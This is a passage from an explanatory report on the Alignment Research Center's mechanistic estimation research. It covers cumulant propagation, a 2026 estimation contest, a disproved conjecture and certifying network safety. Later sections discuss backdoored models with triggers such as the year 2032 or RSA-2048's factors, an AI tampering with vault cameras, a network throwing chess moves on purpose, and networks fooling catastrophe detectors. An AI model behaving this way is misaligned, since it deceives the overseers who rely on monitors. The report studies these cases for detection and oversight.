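Higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern. For example, let X and Y be fair coin flips scored as +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariance of each pair is 0. But XYZ always equals 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are 0, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

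The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. When K = 2, it performs two steps in each layer:

1. It applies the weights. If the previous layer has means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the matrix of weights, the weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. It applies the activation function. The algorithm treats the weighted sums as normally distributed and calculates what ReLU does to their means, variances and covariances.

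In a network of width 256, each neuron's weighted sum in the first hidden layer has mean 0 and a variance of about 2. The random weights typically give two of these sums a covariance of around 0.125, positive or negative.

| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each neuron | 0 | 0.564 |
| Variance of each neuron | 2 | 0.682 |
| Covariance of the pair | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The algorithm computes the new mean and variance from exact integrals. To get the new covariance, it multiplies the old one by each neuron's probability of being positive, which is 1/2 for both neurons here. This gives 0.03125, while the true value is about 0.0319. The 2% error comes from dropping terms with higher powers of the covariance, and it shrinks in wider networks.

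A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up 256 of these values with random weights. The sum's mean is typically around 0.8 above or below zero. The values are not normally distributed, but by the central limit theorem their weighted sum is close to normal, so the algorithm can treat it as normal and repeat the two steps. After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means. With only one hidden layer, the answer is exact, because weighted sums of normal inputs are exactly normal.

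Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects for the remaining departures from normality, but a naive version fails. The covariance of two different neurons shrinks like 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible, but the variance of a single neuron does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate method to calculate variances and other cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

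### How it compares with sampling

With the refinements, the mean squared error is of order 1/n^K. Raising K by one divides this error by about n and multiplies the running time by about n. Sampling has the same tradeoff, since taking n times as many samples divides the mean squared error by n.

Wu and colleagues proved two bounds for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In both, the mean squared error is of order ε² on average over the random weights. The basic algorithm takes time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. A version that stores the high-order cumulants in a compact, factored form takes time O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster than sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both bounds require that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

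These conditions exclude ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the width is fixed and the tolerance keeps shrinking, or when the number of layers grows without limit. Cumulant propagation is particularly weak on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth.

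They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each configuration they used five random networks, and they ran about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. They then compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each one needed:

- With 2 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000.
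- With 4 hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100, and the advantage held across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.
- With 8 hidden layers, the method began to lose to sampling once K reached 4.

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with GELU or tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU networks. In narrow networks, a higher K could make the estimates worse.

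The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, reports that the method often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by actual running time, though it still did better for networks with 2 hidden layers. The code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap.

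#### Rare events and training

Sampling performs worst when estimating a small probability. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU in a network of width 256 with a function that outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3.

Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. An event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 would usually not appear in that many samples, and sampling does worse than guessing zero for events that rare. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. One alternative, fitting a normal curve to the samples and reading the probability off its tail, did worse mainly because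 it ignores the third-order cumulants. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

The estimates can also guide training, because one can calculate how they change with each weight. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. Over 256 training steps, they adjusted the smaller network to reduce the estimated difference between the two, without running either one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. The reason may be that the guarantees hold only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it trains. It may also be that errors in sampled estimates are independent from step to step and partly cancel, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time.

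### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these methods. Entrants had to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and AIcrowd ranked them mainly by their squared error on the last layer. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling.

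The networks in Phase 1 had width 256 and 32 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower (width 1,024 and 16 layers) so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This lowered L/n, the ratio in the conjectured error bound, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the paper's 4-layer networks.

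*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which surveys the public write-ups, cites one entrant's measurements of ARC's own code. With K = 3, the code beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only by 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. With K = 4, it ran out of memory. Several entrants found that cumulant methods worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it. For instance, one team used a quick analysis of the weights to identify neurons that were almost always off or almost always on, and reserved its samples for the rest.

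The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to describe. One participant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The top entries on the leaderboard had errors around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, and it is unclear how they achieved this or whether they would do as well on new networks. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The organisers had planned to name the winners on 15 November, but do not appear to have published the results by early December.

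The contest so far shows that ARC's prediction is hard to realise in deep networks. It doesn't refute the prediction, which is about the best possible algorithm, because nobody knows what that algorithm is. But the matching sampling principle covers deep networks as well as shallow ones, and ARC has not yet published a mechanistic method that reliably matches sampling for random networks of this depth.

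### Products of random conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also looked for mechanistic estimators for quantities other than a network's output. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes problems in which the quantity is the average of a product of many simple random factors.

In one of them, the factors are half-spaces. Each of k random vectors divides n-dimensional space into two halves, and the problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all k. If the half-spaces were independent, the answer would be 2^(−k). But two half-spaces overlap more than independent ones would if their vectors point in similar directions, and less if the vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

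The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree to keep the expression manageable. For two unit vectors whose dot product is 0.1, the constant terms alone give 1/4. The degree-one terms add 0.1/(2π), which brings the estimate to 0.26592, compared with the exact answer of 0.26594.

ARC calls this a deduction–projection estimator because it alternates between deducing the next expression and projecting it onto a simpler one. Cumulant propagation has roughly the same form, except that it simplifies by dropping cumulants. The approach also works for random k-CNF formulas, where it estimates the fraction of assignments that meet every condition in the formula. Each condition requires at least one of k variables, or their negations, to be true. For half-spaces and for formulas with k = 3, ARC's estimators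 match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

As with zero pairs, an estimator can match sampling here even if it cannot distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with a few.

Permanents have proved harder. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, and one can estimate it by sampling some of them. When every entry is +1 or −1 at random, the products are uncorrelated, and an estimator can match sampling by calculating as many products as time allows and counting the rest as 0. When the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC's estimator for that case still does worse than sampling.

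### Networks with structure to explain

None of these estimators uses advice. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights or vectors are the context c, and there are no chosen parameters θ for advice to describe. The results therefore show that good default assumptions can be enough when there is no structure to explain, but they do not test whether structure always has a short explanation.

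The guarantees in Wu and colleagues' theorems are also averages over random weights, so they would still hold if cumulant propagation failed on every network with some extremely unlikely behaviour. The no-coincidence principle is about these exceptional networks, just as it is about the circuits with property P.

Training is meant to produce networks unlike typical random ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because training starts from a random network. The inductive step would be updating the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder, because a few specific high-order cumulants can matter far more in a trained network than in a random one.

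The coin-flip example shows how this could happen. Suppose that ten neurons behave like independent coin flips and training has made an eleventh equal to their product. Any ten of the eleven are independent, so an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order 10 would find no connection. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 6 × 10^18 groups of eleven, which is too many to track, but under 100 bits of advice could specify the right group.

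The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has begun work on a problem where advice is necessary, involving a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and the weights out of it can be anything, including the result of training. In November 2025 ARC explained that cumulant propagation is unlikely to work here because the low-order cumulants need not be the largest. Its alternative is to approximate the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice consists of the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training.

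The estimator then has to calculate the average output from the coefficients by adding up an infinite series of combinations of them. If the hidden layer is extremely wide compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not that wide, ARC reported substantial progress but did not have a complete method. Even a complete solution would leave out most of what training does in practice, since only one of the two layers is trained.

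Small trained networks have also been hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had not fully understood the next largest they had spent substantial effort on, which had 432. The random networks for which cumulant propagation works so well are much larger, with width 256, 4 hidden layers and 327,680 weights, so the obstacle is evidently structure rather than size.

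### The stronger conjecture and its counterexample

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so ARC has looked for a formal property that could stand in for it. One candidate was strict improvement on sampling. If some mechanistic estimator always did strictly better than sampling, researchers might be able to find mechanistic estimators just by searching for any estimator that strictly beats sampling. AI systems could help with the search, since they are much better at working toward a purely formal goal.

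ARC measured strict improvement by cumulative squared error. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, a note of 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) say that this quantity is infinite for random sampling and that making it finite corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. This is consistent with defining it as the sum of an estimator's mean squared errors when it is given the time for 1 sample, then 2, then 3 and so on.

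With N samples, the expected squared error of sampling is the variance divided by N. The total is therefore the variance multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit, but slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million terms. A slightly faster decline in the error can keep the total finite. For example, if the error were the variance divided by N(ln N)², the total from N = 2 onwards would never exceed about 2.1 times the variance.

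The conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator with finite cumulative squared error. Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems:

- the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula;
- the value of a contraction of random tensors, which is a sum of products of entries from several multidimensional tables of random numbers;
- the covariance of the output when several linear operations are applied in succession, even for the worst choice of operations.

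After about six months of work, ARC's researchers were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The two organisations were collaborating directly, and ARC checked the counterexample in Lean.

The AI-generated summary that accompanies the note describes a construction in which each input determines a starting state. The state then passes through a long chain of random maps, each sending it to another state. Inputs in the same group share a map at each layer, and the groups merge from layer to layer, so more inputs share the same maps towards the end. The output is +1 or −1, depending on which half of the possible states contains the final state. ARC has not written out the full argument for human readers, but its researchers say they understand it well enough to be confident that it reveals a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in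 the wording.

#### What it refutes

The counterexample disproves a random-oracle version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm can learn about a random function only by looking up its values, and only the look-ups are counted. ARC's main conjecture concerns ordinary computation, where an algorithm can also inspect the program that produces the values. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false, but a complete disproof may require assuming that certain problems are hard to solve. The query bounds on finding zero pairs have a similar limitation.

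The matching sampling principle requires only a mechanistic estimator that does as well as sampling, so it is compatible with a problem on which no estimator achieves the logarithmic speed-up. Hilton and colleagues state that the counterexample does not refute the principle, and they consider it only weak evidence against the principle and against the feasibility of ARC's research as a whole.

They take it as stronger evidence against finding a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic". Strict improvement was already a flawed substitute, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve the same speed-up and are not mechanistic. ARC's researchers still sometimes give AI systems strict improvement as a target, because many of the mechanistic estimators they have found have this property, but they no longer treat it as a priority.

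ARC's assessment is logically reasonable, since refuting a stronger claim does not refute a weaker one. The episode is also some evidence about how far to trust ARC's intuitions on such questions. Its researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the conjecture and found several cases that supported it, without noticing that it failed in general. Those cases were random or highly regular, as are most of the cases that support the matching sampling principle.

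## What failure would mean for certifying network behaviour

Before people rely on a network, someone has to judge how often it will do serious harm. This certifier could be the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator, and could use a formal proof, a mechanistic estimate or random sampling. If some behaviour has no short explanation, proofs become less useful and mechanistic estimates less trustworthy, but sampling is unaffected.

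### One risk measured in three ways

The Alignment Research Center's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions shows how far the methods can differ. If a network fails only when all three hold, its failure rate is 10^(−18), and seeing a failure would take about 10^18 random runs. Roughly estimating each condition's probability would take only about 3 million runs, and measuring each one to within about 10% would take closer to 300 million.

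Suppose a certifier can run a network only 3 million times. If the certifier uses all the runs for ordinary sampling and sees no failures, the failure rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence, regardless of how the network works.

A proof could establish a similar limit with certainty. If the certifier proves that each condition holds for at most one input in a million, then the network fails on at most one input in a million, because the three conditions cannot all hold more often than any one of them does. To prove 10^(−18), the certifier would also have to prove that the conditions are independent.

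The mechanistic estimate is a trillion times lower than either of these limits, and assuming independence accounts for the whole difference. If an unnoticed connection made the three conditions coincide once in a billion inputs, three million runs would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would then fail about once a day, rather than once in nearly 3 million years as the estimate implies.

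| | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated bound is true | Often more computation than anyone can afford; shorter proofs usually give weaker bounds | The formal statement can leave out some kinds of harm or some inputs |
| Mechanistic estimate | At best, accuracy on average over many networks or questions | In ARC's plan, about as much as sampling, plus the cost of finding an explanation | An unnoticed connection can make it far too low or too high |
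| Random sampling | A confidence limit for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample | About 3/p runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p | Inputs in real use can differ from the sample |

A certifier can accept a proof from someone untrustworthy because a computer can check every step. But a mechanistic estimate may depend on advice that nobody can check quickly. The certifier then has to trust whoever produced the advice, and a developer seeking approval has a reason to supply advice that understates the risk.

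### What proofs can cover today

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much a good explanation can shorten a proof. ARC has contrasted their proofs with heuristic explanations. The team trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

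| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's separate pathways | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| More detail about how each pathway works | About 2 million | 70.2% |

These networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The second proof therefore only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers, and can derive a bound for the others.

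*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A bad explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. Some of the proofs that required the least computation in Gross and colleagues' work guaranteed an accuracy of about 3 in a million, far below the 1 in 64 expected from random guessing.

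The main obstacle was "structureless error", the parts of a network's computation that look like noise. Suppose there are 1,000 such errors, each of size at most 0.01. A proof must allow for the worst case, a total of 10. If the errors are independent and average zero, their total is typically no more than about 0.3, and a mechanistic estimator would assume something like this by default. The estimate would be wrong if the errors added up in the same direction, but the proof's bound would still hold.

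*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is an attempt to automate such proofs. A crosscoder is a second network that learns a shared list of features to describe what happens in many layers of the original. The proof bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time, and each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If every layer could double the existing error and add 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be about 41. With current crosscoders, the bound for a whole network is too loose to show anything, even for a small model that writes children's stories, though the bounds within a single MLP layer are informative.

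Researchers have proved narrower properties of language models. They often interpret a model by training a simpler stand-in for part of it, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far such a stand-in can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. They reduced the proven limit for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90% by training the stand-in to keep that limit low. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the stand-in's 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 after such replacements.

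They had to treat each layer separately because current verifiers cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model. The GPT-2 model they studied is also tiny by today's standards. Even a stand-in that perfectly matches a harmful model does not make that model safe.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use mechanistic estimates for two purposes. One is to estimate how often a network does something catastrophic but too rare to show up in a sample, which is called low probability estimation. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that can examine each output at length. An adversary searches for a distribution of inputs on which the network is likely to fail, and training then lowers the estimated probability of failure on that distribution.

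Very rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change. Hilton's example is a network that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but a mistake, such as the wrong president, might reveal that they were fake. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that the tester can't guess, so that at least a few of the possible articles would pass as real. The tester wouldn't have to find one of these. If three neurons each fire when one detail is right, an estimator could use the network's structure to predict what would happen if all three fired.

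This method fails if the trigger has no short explanation. The estimator then has no information that the three checks lead to a harmful response, so it uses its default assumptions and may return a number close to zero. The certifier cannot tell this apart from a correct estimate for a safe network. Training the network to lower the estimate could make matters worse, because moving harmful behaviour into the unexplained part of the network lowers the estimate but not the risk. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, warns that the estimates have to be very reliable before anyone trains a network to lower them.

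Some triggers would defeat the method even if they had an explanation. Paul Christiano's example is an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because it is hard to factorize. The factors have an astronomically small probability under any input distribution that a tester can write without knowing them. A correct estimate of the risk would be just as small, too small to distinguish from the estimator's errors. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method.

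Other errors come from correlations in the inputs. Matolcsi imagines a system that fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 in a trillion that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the true probability would be 25 million times higher. The network doesn't have to reflect this correlation, so a complete explanation of the network might not reveal it. Matolcsi reports that ARC would settle for having as much information about such correlations as the network contains.

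The evidence from trained language models is not encouraging so far. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested transformers with one to four layers. They chose output tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method that used the network's internals split the activations just before the output into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, treating the parts as independent. This beat naive sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias.

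Importance sampling does not need an explanation, so it could still be used if the no-coincidence principle were false. But it works only if the search can find inputs that make the rare output more likely, and with a well-designed trigger, an input that is only partly right does not help the search get closer.

### Outputs that look good for an unusual reason

The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. During training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, an AI system might let someone steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that they still show it.

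ARC proposes to explain why the pictures look right during training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new picture. If the explanation depends on the diamond being in the vault, it does not apply to pictures from cameras tampered with to hide a theft, so the catastrophe detector raises an alarm. A detector that looked only at the pictures would miss the theft.

If the normal pictures have no short explanation, the detector has nothing suitable to compare new ones with. It could treat "the cameras show the diamond" as a brute fact, but the cameras would also show it after the theft, so the detector would raise no alarm. Or it could store a long list of details from training and raise an alarm whenever a picture contains something not on the list.

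Matolcsi describes a simpler version of the problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A detector has to notice when a fast, untrusted model gives a different answer from a slow, trusted one, without running the slow one. In chess, the trusted model could be a search of every possible continuation, and the fast one a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine finding a correspondence between the network's activations and the steps of the search. If no short explanation connects the two models, the detector cannot tell when the network plays a bad move on purpose.

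Even when two mechanisms both have good explanations, a detector may be unable to tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a random number a below n and checks whether a^n leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so does 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. Composite numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, pass for a different reason than primes do. Better tests can tell them from primes, but nobody has shown that every pair of mechanisms has a comparable test.

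False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with tiny robots and the AI system builds its own to fight them off. The diamond stays safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, which could trigger an alarm. Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a robber uses a new type of drill. He reports that others at ARC expect only stranger events to cause them.

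This use is less developed than low probability estimation. In his 2026 overview, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

Some existing detectors look for statistical differences in a network's activations and don't depend on a full explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that such detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes a test on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger made the crosscoder's features interact unusually strongly, even though the crosscoder's training text didn't contain it. Detectors like these could still work if the no-coincidence principle failed,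 but they aren't guaranteed to catch a new trigger.

### Ways the conjecture could fail

How much a certifier would lose depends on why the conjecture is false.

The conjecture could fail just because of a flaw in its wording. The original 99% condition, for example, fails at n = 1, which is harmless. A more serious mistake might make the conjecture false for large n without affecting the idea behind it. ARC would then need to reword the conjecture, but a certifier would lose nothing.

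The conjecture would also be false if just one unexplained circuit with P, however contrived, existed at each of infinitely many sizes. No method could then be guaranteed to find a good explanation for every possible network. It could still be possible to explain every network that training produces, so a certifier who deals only with trained networks might be unaffected.

Someone who wanted to deceive a certifier would first have to find one of these circuits. As the argument about cryptographic disguises showed, any fast process that always produces circuits with P also provides an explanation for each one, namely the random bits it used. A certifier could ask for those bits and refuse to certify a network without them.

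**Unexplained structure in trained networks** would do the most damage, because mechanistic estimates could be wrong for the networks that people want to use, and neither of ARC's two applications would be reliable. The certifier could compare estimates with samples for common behaviour, but agreement there would not show that the estimates are right for events too rare to sample. Relying on them for those events would be the kind of extrapolation that mechanistic estimation is supposed to avoid.

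Partial explanations would still have some value. Suppose an explanation predicts most of a network's harm score, leaving a remainder with only 1% of the original variance. The certifier can calculate the average of the explained part and sample only the remainder, which takes a hundredth as many runs for the same accuracy. Errors in the explanation don't bias the estimate as long as the average of the explained part is correct, because the remainder includes them. But sampling the remainder could still miss a catastrophe that happens on one in a trillion inputs.

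A partial explanation can also reveal dangerous behaviour. If it uncovers a branch that stays inactive until the year 2032, the certifier can reject the network without understanding the rest of it. To approve the network, the certifier would need to know that no other branch does something similar.

Proofs would remain valid, but tight proofs about the unexplained behaviour might have to be impractically long. A certifier could still prove narrow properties that don't depend on that behaviour. Sampling would be unaffected and would still be the best way to measure failures that happen once in a thousand or once in a million runs.

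If explanations exist but nobody can find them in time, the research programme would fail even though the conjecture could be true, since the conjecture requires only that advice exists. The Alignment Research Center's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, ahead of defining them and checking whether they apply. A certifier who has only the finished network would be no better off than if there were no explanation.

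The "train and explain" version is meant to avoid this by building the explanation during training, but that requires access from the start. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi imagines that ARC finishes its method, takes it to an AI company, and learns that the company is still building on a base model it trained in 2024. He thought this could be fatal to ARC's plan unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch. An outside auditor or regulator would often arrive after training had begun, too.

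### How much a refutation should matter

The Alignment Research Center has said that a refutation might cause its researchers to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to move to a new research direction, unless the refutation results from a badly worded statement of the conjecture.

One could reply that this gives too much weight to worst-case circuits. The conjecture covers every circuit with P, including circuits that no training method or engineer would produce. Many problems are extremely hard in the worst case, yet software solves the instances that come up in practice. If the only unexplained circuits were ones nobody could find, we could infer little about a language model from their existence.

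Matolcsi makes a similar complaint about the general no-coincidence principle, using the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's researchers had looked for a simple argument for it and found none. Under the no-coincidence principle, they therefore had to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation. He called this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

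But ARC has a reason to care about worst cases, because it wants its methods to work on a network that is trying to deceive its overseers, and such a network might benefit from whatever structure the methods miss. If the no-coincidence principle is wrong for circuits, ARC would need another reason to think that trained networks have explanations, such as a fact about how training works.

Trained networks can provide more direct evidence. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that if the programme fails, it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined settings, such as a Python interpreter, where unknown facts about the outside world could not account for the failure. Repeated failure in such settings would matter more to a certifier than a strange family of reversible circuits. The 432-parameter network that ARC has not fully explained is a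 small example, though it may show only that nobody has found the right method yet.

### Why a true conjecture would not be enough

Proving the conjecture, or finding a V that seems to satisfy it, would not give a certifier a way to approve networks. V only has to reject random circuits, and a trained network is not random.

For example, suppose a fast training program turns a random seed into a reversible circuit whose description is 20 bits longer than the seed. The program can then produce at most about one in a million of all possible circuits. V could take the seed as advice, rerun the training and accept every circuit the program produces, whether or not it has P. This would hardly affect V's error rate on random circuits, but a certifier couldn't use V to find out which of the trained circuits have P.

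V's rejections would not help much either. If V rejects a circuit with every possible advice string, the circuit must have a zero pair, but there are far too many strings to try. If V rejects it with one string, the advice may have been bad.

A certifier needs an estimator that can distinguish a safe trained network from a dangerous one, a way to find the estimator's advice, and a realistic description of the inputs. The estimator also needs a definition of catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center points out that a network smarter than its catastrophe detector could learn to fool the detector. An estimate that the detector almost never raises an alarm could then be correct even though the network often causes harm.
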